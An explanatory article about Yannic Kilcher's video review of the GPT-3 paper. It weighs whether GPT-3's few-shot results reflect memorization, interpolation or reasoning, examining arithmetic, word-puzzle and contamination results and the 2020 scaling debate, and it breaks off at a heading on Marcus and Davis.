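# Yannic Kilcher's video review of the GPT-3 paper and his reading of scaling

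## The GPT-3 paper and Kilcher's video of 29 May 2020

GPT-3 is a language model built by OpenAI and trained to predict the next piece of a text from what precedes it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), released on 28 May 2020, reported that GPT-3 could translate sentences, answer trivia questions and add small numbers after seeing a handful of examples, with no extra training for any of those tasks. On 29 May, Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher who explains new papers on YouTube, published a video review of the paper that runs a little over an hour. Most of the review explains the paper, but about a third of the way in, Kilcher turns to his own view of what the model is doing when it gets an answer right.

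According to The Gradient's *Yannic Kilcher on Being an AI Researcher and Educator*, Kilcher took his doctorate in the data analytics lab at ETH Zurich and became chief technology officer of DeepJudge, a start-up that makes software for processing legal documents. In his "Paper Explained" videos, he talks through a research paper without appearing on screen. He told the host of DagsHub's podcast interview *Simplifying Complex Ideas with Yannic Kilcher* that he posted his first videos in 2017 because YouTube had plenty for beginners but very little to help someone move from a university course to current research. For a long time he got perhaps a hundred views. When the pandemic slowed life down, he set out to upload every day alongside his doctoral work.

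Kilcher records mostly in a single take, and he prefers to sleep between reading a paper and recording the review because the explanation flows better the next day. He had one night at most with the GPT-3 paper, which runs past sixty pages with its appendices. He also does not re-implement the papers he reviews, so his evidence about GPT-3 was largely what OpenAI had published.

### How GPT-3 works

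A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, a computer runs the model on real text and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. The penalty at each step is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the true next token. The penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. To generate text, software picks a token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

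Predicting the next word is a broad skill, because almost anything can turn up next. Brown and colleagues used this sentence as an example in one of their prompts: "George bought some baseball equipment, a ball, a glove, and a ..." A model that puts most of its probability on "bat" has learned something about baseball, or at least about how people write about it, without anyone having to label the sentence as a sports question.

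GPT-3's design was close to that of its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2. Both are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention, which lets the model draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. In the one architectural change that Brown and colleagues describe, attention in alternating layers of GPT-3 covers only a nearby band of tokens instead of the whole text. The model can take in 2,048 tokens at once, a limit known as its context window.

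GPT-3 differed from its forerunners in size. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, the largest forerunner Brown and colleagues list had 17 billion, and GPT-3 has 175 billion, arranged in 96 layers. In his video description, Kilcher calls it ten times larger than anything built before. The paper makes a narrower claim, comparing GPT-3 only with earlier "non-sparse" models, which use all their weights on every token.

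The training text came from five collections. By far the largest was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which OpenAI cut from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes by keeping pages that resembled high-quality reference texts and removing near-duplicates. To this it added WebText2, a set of web pages gathered by collecting links, along with two collections of books and the English Wikipedia. OpenAI did not draw on them in proportion to their size:

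| Collection | Average passes during training | Share of training | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 3.4 | 3% | 3 billion |
| WebText2 | 2.9 | 22% | 19 billion |
| First book collection | 1.9 | 8% | 12 billion |
| Common Crawl after filtering | 0.44 | 60% | 410 billion |
| Second book collection | 0.43 | 8% | 55 billion |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Training used 300 billion tokens from a pool of 499 billion. It covered Wikipedia more than three times but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. With this uneven sampling, Brown and colleagues deliberately accepted a little overfitting (too close a fit to the particular training text) in return for better text.

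They also tried to remove passages that overlapped with the model's tests. A bug in the filter missed some of them, and by the time they found out, retraining was too expensive. Chuan Li estimated in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a June 2020 overview, that a single training run would cost at least $4.6 million at the lowest cloud rates then available.

Li, the chief science officer of the computing company Lambda, also found the ratio of training text to weights awkward. By Li's estimate, GPT-2 had between six and seven tokens of training text for every weight, while GPT-3 had fewer than three. Li raised the suspicion that, with so many weights, the model might be storing its training data and matching prompts against it. At four bytes per weight, the finished model fills 700 gigabytes, the same size that Lambda's *GPT-3 A Hitchhiker's Guide*, a reading list from the same summer, gives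 for the filtered training text. This makes the suspicion reasonable, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 keeps a copy of its training text, and the weights would fit in half the space at lower precision.

### Prompts in place of training

Before GPT-3, the standard way to adapt a language model to a particular task was fine-tuning. Engineers trained the finished model further on examples of that task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, each labeled with the correct answer. This changed the model's weights and produced a separate version for each task, such as one for translation and another for judging whether a film review is favorable.

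Brown and colleagues had three complaints about fine-tuning. Someone has to collect a new set of examples for every task. A large model trained on a narrow set can also learn accidental regularities in it, and then score well on the test while being worse at the underlying job than its score suggests. And people don't need thousands of examples, since they can usually make a decent attempt at a task after being told what to do and shown one or two cases.

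GPT-3's users would put the examples in the prompt instead. A short translation prompt looks like this:

```
Translate English to French:
sea otter => loutre de mer
peppermint => menthe poivrée
cheese =>
```

The model then predicts what comes next, as it always does, and the most likely continuation is "fromage". This is a small few-shot prompt because it has two worked examples. Without the peppermint line it would be one-shot, and with only the instruction it would be zero-shot. The paper's few-shot tests usually used 10 to 100 examples, the number that would fit in the context window. The researchers drew them at random from the practice material that came with each test.

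GPT-3's weights don't change while it processes a prompt, so it retains nothing from the prompt afterwards, and the next person who wants a translation has to include the sea otter example again. Brown and colleagues call the process in-context learning. They describe it as a fast inner loop within a slow outer one. The outer loop is training, in which the model acquires a broad set of skills. The inner loop takes place within a single prompt, as the model adapts to the task.

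It is less clear whether "learning" is the right word for the inner loop. Nobody could work out "fromage" from the French words for otter and peppermint, so the model must have picked it up from French text during training. The examples signal which of its many abilities the user wants. This explanation is less obviously sufficient for some of the paper's other tasks, such as using an invented word in a sentence after the prompt defines it. Brown and colleagues devised several such tasks because the training text was unlikely to contain them directly. In a footnote to their introduction, they say that their terms are meant to leave open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes a pattern it met in training, and they call this an important issue.

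### The video

Kilcher's review is 1 hour, 4 minutes and 30 seconds long. He was posting videos daily at the time. The day before, he had covered a system for detecting objects in images, and the day after, he posted a programming tutorial on that system. He opens the GPT-3 video's description with the question "How far can you go with ONLY language modeling?" and calls the results astounding.

Let's Play Index's catalog page for the video, *GPT-3*, lists 23 chapters with their starting times. Kilcher spends the first 17 minutes on background. He starts with language models and their training text, then covers model size and transformers before reaching fine-tuning at 7:25. The chapter on in-context learning starts at 10:15 and, at seven minutes, is the longest. The experimental results begin at 17:15, with question answering at 19:10.

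The chapter "What I think is happening" runs from 23:10 to 28:50. It is named for Kilcher's opinion, unlike the chapters around it, which are named for parts of the paper or types of test. He then returns to the results where he had left off, with translation.

Kilcher gave his general verdict with most of the tests still to come. Apart from this chapter, the video follows the paper's order almost exactly, and a reviewer who does that would normally save the verdict for the end. He went on to cover puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, common-sense questions, reading comprehension and SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tests. He then turned to the tasks that look most like thinking, including arithmetic at 41:40, unscrambling words at 48:30, analogies from the SAT college-entrance exam at 50:30 and made-up words at 58:10. Viewers therefore heard his explanation before more than half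 an hour of results and could check it against each one.

Kilcher spent only 30 seconds on reading comprehension, but nearly seven minutes on arithmetic and six on the news articles that GPT-3 wrote. A two-minute chapter near the end, at 61:10, covers contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. The video has no chapters for the paper's sections on its own limitations and on social effects such as misuse and bias.

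Let's Play Index lists 206,575 views for the hour-long video, counted no later than October 2025. Kilcher's channel had 284,000 subscribers at the time of the count. Lambda put the video first in its 2020 list of the best GPT-3 videos. The paper itself won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS 2020, one of the main machine learning conferences.

On 6 June 2020, eight days after the review, Kilcher discussed the paper again with Tim Scarfe and Connor Shorten in *OpenAI GPT-3* (2020), an episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. Two segments deal with YouTube comments on his video. Another is titled "Is GPT-3 reasoning?", and a later one is about "memorization machines".

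Those titles name the two sides of the question the video raised. Suppose someone asks GPT-3 for 248 plus 371 and it produces 619. It may have added the digits column by column and carried the one. In the debate, reasoning means applying a general procedure like this, which also works on cases unlike those in the training data. Or GPT-3 may have blended stored examples that resemble the prompt into a likely answer, which is interpolation. If that exact sum appeared on a web page in the training text and GPT-3 reproduced it, that would be memorization.

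All three look the same on the screen. A correct answer of 619 can't distinguish between them, and neither can a high average score if the test resembles the training text closely enough. The useful evidence is where the model fails and how it handles problems that its training text probably didn't contain.

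## Kilcher's explanation of GPT-3's answers, tested on the paper's results

The chapter list and description of Kilcher's video give the title of his explanation, "What I think is happening", but not his argument or his comments on particular tests. Whispering-GPT's public dataset *yannic-kilcher-transcript* holds machine-made transcripts of his videos, but its description doesn't summarize them. These descriptions alone don't contain enough to quote or paraphrase him. Li's overview of GPT-3, published on 3 June 2020, five days after the video, addresses the same question and explains the interpolation view in enough detail to compare with OpenAI's results. Li doesn't credit the view to anyone, so it may or may not have come from Kilcher.

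### Prompt examples as filters

Kilcher considered two explanations of what the examples in a few-shot prompt do. They might teach the model how to reason about the task, which he thought would be amazing if true. He found it more plausible that training compresses the dataset into the weights, and that the examples work as "filters" that pick out stored material resembling them. The model then "interpolates" the material that responds most strongly to produce its output. In this explanation, more examples improve the answers because they make the filter more precise.

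In Kilcher's explanation, the English and French word pairs in the sea otter translation prompt would lead GPT-3 to recall word lists, menus and bilingual pages from its training data. The word "cheese" would narrow these down, and GPT-3 would blend what remains into "fromage" without having to work anything out.

"Filter" and "response" are loose terms, though. Li doesn't identify any operation inside the network that does the filtering, and if any kind of blending is allowed, the account can explain any correct answer after the fact. It needs to rule something out to be worth testing. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a later essay skeptical of scaling, adds such a limit by arguing that interpolation works locally and can't discover an overall trend. In the essay's example, a network learns the curve y = x² from points with x between 0 and 10. It will do well at x = 6.5, because it has seen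 points on either side. At x = 100 the right answer is 10,000, but a network that continues in a straight line from the edge of its data would give about 1,900.

If GPT-3 interpolates, its scores should be high where the training text contains many similar cases and drop steeply where it contains few or none. The scores should drop much less if GPT-3 uses a general procedure.

Li argued that GPT-3 is good at producing language but weaker at reasoning about a passage it hasn't seen. The evidence was that GPT-3 translates well, especially into English, but does worse on BoolQ, a test in which the model reads a short passage and answers a yes-or-no question about it. GPT-3 scored 76.4% on BoolQ, against 91.0% for the best fine-tuned system. This is weak evidence, because GPT-3 was given only 32 examples, while the fine-tuned systems had trained on the task. Even with fine-tuning, an older model,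 BERT-Large, scored only 77.4%. Much of the gap could come from GPT-3's lack of fine-tuning.

### Trivia, news and pronouns

The question-answering tests ask for facts without letting the model look anything up. Brown and colleagues used three sets of questions and compared GPT-3 with a version of T5, a Google model, fine-tuned for this kind of test:

| Test | No examples | One example | Few-shot | Fine-tuned T5 |
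|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% | 60.5% |
| WebQuestions | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% | 44.7% |
| Natural Questions | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% | 36.6% |

A high score here can't settle much about whether GPT-3 can reason. No procedure will tell you who wrote a given novel, so the facts must be in the weights either way. But adding examples to the prompt nearly triples the score on WebQuestions, and the examples can't have supplied the facts, since they answer other questions. GPT-3 must have had many of the answers already and failed to produce them, at least in the form the test required, until the examples showed it what kind of answer to give. That is very close to what Li means by a filter.

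The news-writing test shows filtering even more clearly. When the researchers gave GPT-3 only the opening of a proposed news story, it often treated the line as a tweet and wrote replies. They fixed this by putting three complete news articles in the prompt. GPT-3 surely didn't learn to write news from three articles, so they must have helped by indicating which of the many kinds of text it had absorbed was wanted.

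To test how convincing the generated articles were, Brown and colleagues took 25 headlines with their subtitles from newser.com and asked about 80 Americans per model to tell the machine's articles from the real ones. People were right about 52% of the time with GPT-3, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 86% of the time with a deliberately bad model. For GPT-3 articles of around 500 words, the figure was also 52%.

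The GPT-3 article that fooled the most readers describes a split in the United Methodist Church. It mentions an earlier split in 1968, when a tenth of the members supposedly left to form the Evangelical United Brethren. The year and the name both come from Methodist history, but the Brethren and the Methodists merged in 1968. GPT-3 put real fragments into a familiar kind of sentence and reversed the relation between them. This is a strong example of blending, but people misremember history in the same way, and one article can't show how the model produces its other text.

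Winograd sentences are supposed to be harder to answer correctly without understanding them. Each has a pronoun that could grammatically refer to either of two things, so the reader needs common sense to choose, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." GPT-3 chose correctly on 88.6% of the 273 classic sentences in the few-shot setting, a few points below people. However, Brown and colleagues found 132 of the sentences in the training text. They also tested GPT-3 on Winogrande, a newer set of sentences selected to be difficult for language models. It scored 77.7% with examples and 70.2% without, compared with 94.0% for people.

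People score only a little lower on the newer Winogrande set than on the classic Winograd set, while GPT-3 drops 11 points with examples and 18 without. If it had a general grasp of trophies and suitcases, the way the newer sentences were selected shouldn't lower its score so much. This supports Kilcher's view that GPT-3 interpolates, or at least that it relies heavily on which words usually go together. Memorization explains less of the difference than one might expect, because the score on the classic set fell by only 2.6% when the researchers removed every sentence they had flagged as possibly seen in training.

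GPT-3 was weakest when it had to compare two sentences. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On ANLI, a deliberately difficult set of such questions, all the smaller models scored about 33%, no better than guessing. In the hardest round, GPT-3 closed a little under half the gap between guessing and the best system. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, while random guessing would score 50%. The researchers tried several phrasings and none worked well.

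The interpolation account roughly predicts this result, since the answer depends on a relation between two particular sentences, and neither has to resemble anything in the training text. But Brown and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 does worse on any task that involves looking back and comparing because it processes text only from left to right. If so, a model capable of some reasoning could still fail here.

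### Arithmetic

Arithmetic is the paper's best test for this dispute, because the procedure is known and the researchers can generate as many new problems as they like. Kilcher and his co-hosts on Machine Learning Street Talk had an eight-minute segment called "Can GPT-3 do math?"

Brown and colleagues wrote 2,000 random problems for each of ten kinds of arithmetic and counted an answer only if every digit was right. These are the few-shot results for addition and subtraction, with the number of different additions possible at each length:

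| Digits (up to) | Possible additions | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 100% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 1 million | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 100 million | 25–26% | 25–26% |
| 5 | 10 billion | 9–10% | 9–10% |

To check whether GPT-3 could have found the answers in its training text, the researchers searched that text for their three-digit problems. They looked for additions written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 got about 1,600 of the additions right, so copies in either form could account for at most about one in a hundred of those correct answers. GPT-3 also did better on subtraction, even though the researchers found fewer copies of those problems.

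Li reached a similar conclusion for five-digit sums by counting. There are 10 billion of them (100,000 × 100,000), so to get a tenth right from memory, GPT-3 would need to have stored a billion. Each takes at least five tokens (two numbers, two signs and the answer), which makes 5 billion tokens. That is more text than the whole of English Wikipedia, and about 1% of the 499 billion tokens in the training collection. Li later changed the total to the 300 billion tokens used in training, which raises the share to 1.7%. A model could reuse 12,345 + 67,890 for the same sum in reverse, which would halve the estimate, but the web is very unlikely to contain even half a billion five-digit sums.

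Li concluded that the network was, to some degree, "learning to work with numbers instead of memorizing their combinations". In the same essay, Li prefers filters and interpolation to reasoning as an explanation. These positions are compatible only if interpolation can mean something looser than retrieving stored sums.

Interpolation can still explain GPT-3's correct sums. The search for copies covered only two ways of writing a sum, and sums appear in many other forms. A receipt might list $248 and $371 above a total of $619 without a plus sign. More importantly, interpolation needs only similar sums, and the web has plenty of small additions from which a model could learn regularities, such as that two even numbers add up to an even number, or that a number in the two hundreds plus one in the three hundreds gives a total in the five or six hundreds. A model that had learned enough of these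 regularities would often be right on sums that weren't in its training data.

Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1, which they took as a sign that it was trying to do the sum rather than looking it up in a table. For 248 plus 371, this mistake gives 519 instead of 619. A table of stored sums would produce that error only by accident, but a collection of learned habits could easily produce it without real calculation. The hundreds digit has to be 5 or 6, depending on whether the tens add up to more than nine. A model that had learned the usual range but not what decides between the two digits would write 519 quite often. The researchers don't report how many of these errors there were, so it's impossible to say what share of GPT-3's wrong answers they explain.

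The fall in accuracy from three-digit to five-digit sums is harder to explain if GPT-3 uses a general procedure. If it added column by column with the same chance of error in each, it would need to be right about 93% of the time per column to get 80.2% of the three-digit sums right (0.93³ ≈ 0.80). It should then get about 70% of the five-digit sums right (0.93⁵ ≈ 0.70), but it got only a seventh of that. Whatever GPT-3 does with short numbers does not simply extend to long ones. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* describes this kind of local success.

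Part of the drop may come from how GPT-3 has to produce its answers, rather than from an inability to add. Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, pointed out in a tweet quoted by Lambda that GPT-3 spends a fixed amount of computation on each token and "can't 'think for a while'". It had to begin its answer immediately, without written working, and many people who understand addition would do badly on five-digit sums under those rules. Tokenization adds another difficulty, because a long number may reach the model in chunks that don't line up with the columns used in addition.

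Two of the other arithmetic tests fit Karpathy's point. There are 10,000 possible problems in multiplying two numbers below 100, the same as in adding them, yet GPT-3 got 29.2% of the products right and all of the sums. Problems with three single digits, such as 6 + (4 × 8), have only 9,000 possibilities, and GPT-3 got 21.3% right. If GPT-3 were limited by how many answers it could memorize, these tests should be among the easiest. They are hard either because they take more steps or because people write them down less often, and it's impossible to tell which from the paper's figures.

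Accuracy rose sharply with size between the next-largest model and GPT-3. The smaller model, with 13 billion weights, got two-digit addition and subtraction right only half the time and every other kind of problem right less than a tenth of the time. On balance, the arithmetic results rule out a stored list of answers and make a full, general method of addition unlikely. Interpolation in Li's loose sense covers most of the possibilities between those two.

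### Scrambled and invented words

For other tasks that the training text was unlikely to contain, Brown and colleagues distorted 10,000 common words in five ways and asked GPT-3 to recover them:

| Distortion | Example | No examples | One example | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols inserted between letters | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n | 8.26% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Middle scrambled, two letters fixed at each end | opoepnnt | 8.91% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
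| Letters moved from the end to the front | lyinevitab | 3.66% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Middle scrambled, one letter fixed at each end | criroptuon | 2.28% | 8.62% | 15.1% |
| Word reversed | stcejbo | 0.09% | 0.48% | 0.44% |

The improvement from the "no examples" column to the few-shot one is the paper's best evidence that GPT-3 learns something from a prompt. GPT-3 can hardly do these puzzles when given only an instruction, but with a hundred examples it is fairly good at some of them. Brown and colleagues think it learns the tasks on the spot, though they concede that they can't be certain such puzzles were missing from the training text. Some surely were in it, since spammers have been putting dots between letters for decades.

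GPT-3 almost never reverses words correctly, even though reversal is the simplest of the five tasks to state and, unlike an anagram, requires only reading the letters backwards, with no searching. A model that took a rule from the examples and applied it should do better on reversal than on unscrambling "criroptuon". GPT-3's scores instead rise with how much of the original word is still in order. "Lyinevitab" contains most of "inevitably" in one piece, while "stcejbo" has none of the letters of "objects" in their original order. This looks like matching a damaged word to the nearest known one.

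Tokenization again makes the result harder to interpret. GPT-3 receives text as tokens that average about 0.7 of a word, not as letters, so to reverse a word it must first have learned how each token is spelled.

In one test, the prompt defines a made-up word and GPT-3 has to use it in a sentence, so there is nothing to look up. The researchers wrote the first answer, about a furry Tanzanian animal called a whatpu, and GPT-3 wrote the next five with no retries. Told that a Gigamuru is a Japanese musical instrument, it wrote, "I have a Gigamuru that my uncle gave me as a gift." For "screeg", to swing a sword at something, it wrote, "We screeghed at each other for several minutes", which has a plausible past tense but a slightly wrong construction.

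All five sentences are passable, so GPT-3 can use a word it has never seen. But it could do this by taking an existing sentence, such as one about a guitar, and changing the noun. The definition of "yalubalu" mentions only a vegetable resembling a big pumpkin, but GPT-3 set its sentence on a trip to Africa, which it took from the researchers' example sentence for "whatpu". Five unscored sentences are weak evidence for or against Kilcher's explanation.

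Brown and colleagues describe a range, from recognizing a task GPT-3 saw in training to learning a new skill entirely from the prompt, and say that where GPT-3 falls on it may vary from task to task. They put translation near the recognition end and think tasks with scrambled or invented words are the most likely to involve new learning.

### What the contamination check can detect

All of this depends on how much of the tests GPT-3 had already seen. Because a bug in OpenAI's filter had left some overlaps in place, Brown and colleagues measured their effect afterwards. In each test, they flagged every example that shared 13 consecutive words with the training text, or that appeared there in full if it was shorter than 13 words. They then scored GPT-3 on only the unflagged examples, where its score should fall if memorized answers had raised the original result.

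In a quarter of the tests, the researchers flagged more than half the examples as overlapping with the training text, yet most scores barely changed when those examples were excluded, and scores didn't tend to fall further on the tests with the most overlap. Many of the flags were also harmless. In three reading-comprehension tests, the researchers flagged more than 90% of the examples, but in every overlap they inspected, the training text contained the passage without the questions and answers. They dropped five other tests because the training text contained nearly all of their material.

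A falling score isn't proof of memorization either. On PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about physical objects, GPT-3 did 3 points worse on the unflagged questions. A model 25 times smaller, with far less capacity to memorize, also did 3 points worse. Brown and colleagues suspected that the flagged questions, some of which the test's writers had taken from web pages, were easier. They couldn't prove it and marked the result with an asterisk.

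The same problem can also hide a real benefit from memorization, if the unflagged examples happen to be easier than the rest. The researchers acknowledge this but think it unlikely to have happened in so many tests at once. Their method also misses reworded text because it looks for 13 matching words in a row, and a trivia question may not share even three in a row with the encyclopedia sentence that answers it.

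"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also reports evidence against wholesale copying. GPT-3 predicted text held back from training almost as well as the text it had trained on, and the gap grew very little with model size. A model that mainly stored passages would predict those passages far better than new text.

None of this bears much on interpolation. Interpolation works from examples that are *similar* to the test question but share no run of 13 words with it, so removing every exact copy would leave them all in place. A direct test would find the training passages most like a given prompt, train the model again without them, and check whether it still gives the same answer. Such passages are called the prompt's nearest neighbors, and the podcast with Kilcher has a short segment titled "Nearest neighbour probes / watermarks". Nobody outside OpenAI could have run the retraining test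 on GPT-3 in 2020, because the company had released neither the training text nor the weights, and OpenAI itself had already found it too expensive to retrain the model even once.

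## Kilcher on scale, and the debate of 2020

Without retraining GPT-3, readers of the paper could still compare it with seven smaller models of the same kind that OpenAI had also trained, and guess what a larger one would do. If GPT-3 only blended stored text, a larger model might just store more text, but if it had started to learn general procedures, a larger model might learn the rest.

### The scaling curve

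Brown and colleagues measured each model's loss, the average of the −log *p* penalty over text held back from training. It falls along a smooth curve as the computation spent on training goes up:

*L* = 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048)

Here *L* is the loss and *C* is the computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a thousand trillion operations a second. GPT-3 took about 3,640 of them. The essayist Gwern Branwen put that number into the formula in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) and got a loss of about 1.73. Multiplying *C* by ten multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.048), or 0.895, so each tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about 10%:

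| Computation | Loss | Equivalent probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 18% |
| 10 times GPT-3 | 1.55 | 21% |
| 100 times | 1.39 | 25% |
| 1,000 times | 1.24 | 29% |

(The last column is the probability that would produce the average penalty if the model gave it to every correct token.) At this rate, halving the loss takes nearly two million times the computation. The curve heads towards zero loss, but it must flatten before then because no model can be certain of every next word.

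A lower loss doesn't show what a model can do, because loss is averaged over every token and most tokens need no reasoning. In Gwern's example, Janelle eats ice cream "because he likes sweet things", and any reader notices the wrong pronoun. Yet always getting such pronouns right, instead of guessing, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, at a stage when the total is one or two bits. A model can therefore gain or lose an important ability with hardly any change in its loss. The loss can also fall because the model has learned more names, dates and stock phrases, and a model that only stored and blended text could improve that way for a long time.

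### Kilcher's video and the June podcast

In the description of his video, Kilcher asks whether a large enough language model can do language tasks "out of the box", and he gave model size its own chapter of a little over two minutes. Neither the description nor the notes for the podcast he joined a week later contain a forecast for larger models. His explanation of GPT-3's answers, that the model filters stored text, doesn't imply one either. A filter should work better with more text, so someone who holds that view can still expect the next model to be much better.

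Four days after the review, Kilcher posted the first part of a series on François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence*, according to Let's Play Index. Chollet argues that developers can achieve high test scores with enough training data, and that intelligence is better measured by how efficiently a system learns new skills. The subject was close to the question GPT-3 had raised, but Kilcher's decision to review the paper doesn't show that he agreed with it.

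The Machine Learning Street Talk episode of 6 June runs for an hour and 52 minutes. Kilcher summarizes the paper in eight minutes, and Tim Scarfe then spends six on the YouTube comments about Kilcher's video. The main show follows, starting with five minutes on whether GPT-3 is reasoning. The hosts spend nearly ten minutes on a segment that combines "memorization machines" with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. The pairing makes sense because looking inside a network is one way to tell a stored answer from a procedure.

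The notes for the math segment mention "system 1/system 2", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for fast, intuitive and slow, deliberate thinking. If Karpathy was right that GPT-3 can't stop to think, it had at best something like system 1. No segment has scaling in its title. The longest, at almost 24 minutes, deals with training data, bias, fairness and politics. The notes list the topics but not which host took which side.

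### Gwern's case for scale

Gwern had suspected that the scaling curve was already bending and that going past 100 billion weights would be hard to justify. GPT-3 went well past that, and the curve did not bend. As a result, Gwern took more seriously the view set out in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The strong form is that once researchers have a design that scales, such as the transformer, they can simply train ever larger versions, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to predict varied data. Gwern ascribes a weaker form to Google's DeepMind, which expected to invent the parts of an intelligent system one by one and scale each.

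One worry is that a bigger model has more room to memorize. In reply, Gwern describes a large network as many smaller models, some of which memorize while others contain general procedures. Those that memorize do well at first because they learn quickly. Gwern guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of worked additions in the space a procedure for addition would take. But storing more sums takes more space, whereas the procedure can handle them without growing.

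By that estimate, a table of all 10,000 two-digit additions takes no more room than the procedure for adding. A three-digit table needs a million entries, and a five-digit table 10 billion. A network that keeps memorizing will run out of room or get new sums wrong. Gwern thinks that with enough varied examples there may be a fairly sudden switch, after which calculating the answer is the simplest way to predict it.

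Gwern had some experimental support for this. In CoinRun and Procgen, video games with computer-generated levels, agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels individually and did worse on new ones, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen.

GPT-3's accuracy falls steeply on longer numbers, so its sums don't show that it had switched from memorizing to using a general procedure. Gwern blames tokenization for some of the trouble with arithmetic, but concedes that a network may see too few examples of rare problems to do better than memorize. Five-digit sums are rare on the web. So reasoning is most likely to appear where the training text is plentiful and varied, which is also where interpolation works best. Gwern describes large models as containing countless sub-models "interpolating over data". GPT-3's good scores therefore fit both views,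 which disagree over whether interpolation turns into a general procedure when there is enough data.

Gwern's other argument is based on the loss. A model first learns which letters are common, then spelling, then which words go together, then grammar. After that, many of the remaining errors take some understanding to avoid, such as writing that ice cream melts in a freezer or having a dead character turn up alive ten sentences later. If the loss keeps falling, the model must be making fewer of those errors too.

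Gwern admits never having found this convincing before GPT-3. It might have taken more text than exists, or a model might have kept absorbing facts and surface detail without learning to reason. GPT-3 made those outcomes look less likely but didn't rule them out.

Gwern thought models with trillions of weights were both possible and useful, on budgets of perhaps $10 million to $100 million, and guessed from the graphs that models would solve tests such as Winogrande by the time they reached 10 trillion weights. Gwern answered "I don't know" to the question of what new abilities would come with a thousand times GPT-3's computation.

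There is a slip in how Gwern sets up that question. The essay has GPT-3 halving GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number uses base-2 logarithms and the second uses natural ones. In natural logarithms GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the drop was only a quarter. The correction actually helps Gwern. By the formula, a thousandfold increase in computation would cut the loss by another 28%, which is slightly more than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. (The comparison is rough in any case, because the two figures come from different test texts.)

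### A disappointing paper

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who works with machine learning, was unimpressed by the same results. In *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* and a long argument in its comments, nostalgebraist said the GPT-3 paper mostly confirmed a familiar trend. Earlier models had grown from 1.5 billion weights to 8, 11 and 17 billion and had kept improving, so it was no great surprise that one with 175 billion was better still.

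The paper's claim to novelty was few-shot learning, and nostalgebraist thought the evidence for it was poor. Few-shot scores don't improve as smoothly with model size as the loss does. The trend is encouraging on some tests, including Winogrande and many of the translation tasks, but much less convincing on many others. These differences aren't visible in the paper's graph of average scores. Nostalgebraist also doubted that the method was much use in practice, since spending a few days preparing labeled examples and fine-tuning on them usually gave better results.

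WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, was one of nostalgebraist's examples of a task where size had stopped helping. A commenter replied that Matt Brockman had closed half the gap on WiC just by rewriting the prompt. GPT-3 had done no better than chance in OpenAI's tests, so OpenAI's prompts must have failed to bring out much of the model's ability.

Another commenter pointed out that all the smaller models had failed at several tasks on which GPT-3 made progress. Flat performance up to one model size is therefore a poor guide to performance at the next. I think this rebuts any confident claim that few-shot learning had stalled, but it is also awkward for enthusiasts, because nobody had predicted which tasks would improve.

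Nostalgebraist wasn't skeptical of language models in general, and drew a comparison to a dog owner reading a badly designed study of whether dogs feel empathy. The owner is sure the dog does, but still thinks the study is bad. GPT-2 had already shown wide knowledge and sensitivity to context with about a hundredth of GPT-3's weights. On this view, few-shot scores partly measure how well a prompt draws out what the model has already learned, which is close to the idea that prompt examples act as filters.

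Connor Leahy, a machine-learning researcher, gave a good example of this in 2021 on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Currents 033*). Two of his friends had raised GPT-3's translation scores by several percentage points by introducing the French text as the work of a masterful translator. Leahy said this worked because GPT-3 learned to imitate whoever might have written a text, and the average internet user isn't a very good translator.

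### Leahy and the single pass

Leahy was a founder of EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build an open version of GPT-3. He once believed that bigger models just memorized more. He changed his mind when he read in the paper that GPT-3 hadn't completed one full pass through its training data. Its output still showed knowledge of subjects that, he thought, couldn't have appeared more than once in the data it had processed. He concluded that it had learned to pick up a new concept from one example, as an adult can with a new word, while a baby needs to hear the word many times.

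He was right about most of the text, but a third of the training came from the three smallest collections, which GPT-3 was trained on more than once. More importantly, a fact can recur even when no page or near-duplicate does, because differently worded pages can give the same date or definition. Testing Leahy's claim would require finding facts that occur only once in the training text, which OpenAI hadn't released.

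Training on a page only once wouldn't rule out memorization anyway. *Can LLMs learn from a single example?* (2023), a post from the research group fast.ai, describes a model whose loss fell in steps during fine-tuning, from 0.8 to 0.5 after the first pass through the data and to under 0.2 after the second. The loss barely improved during the later passes themselves. Other practitioners suggested that the model was recognizing examples it had seen only once or twice.

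### Marcus and Davis's 157 tests

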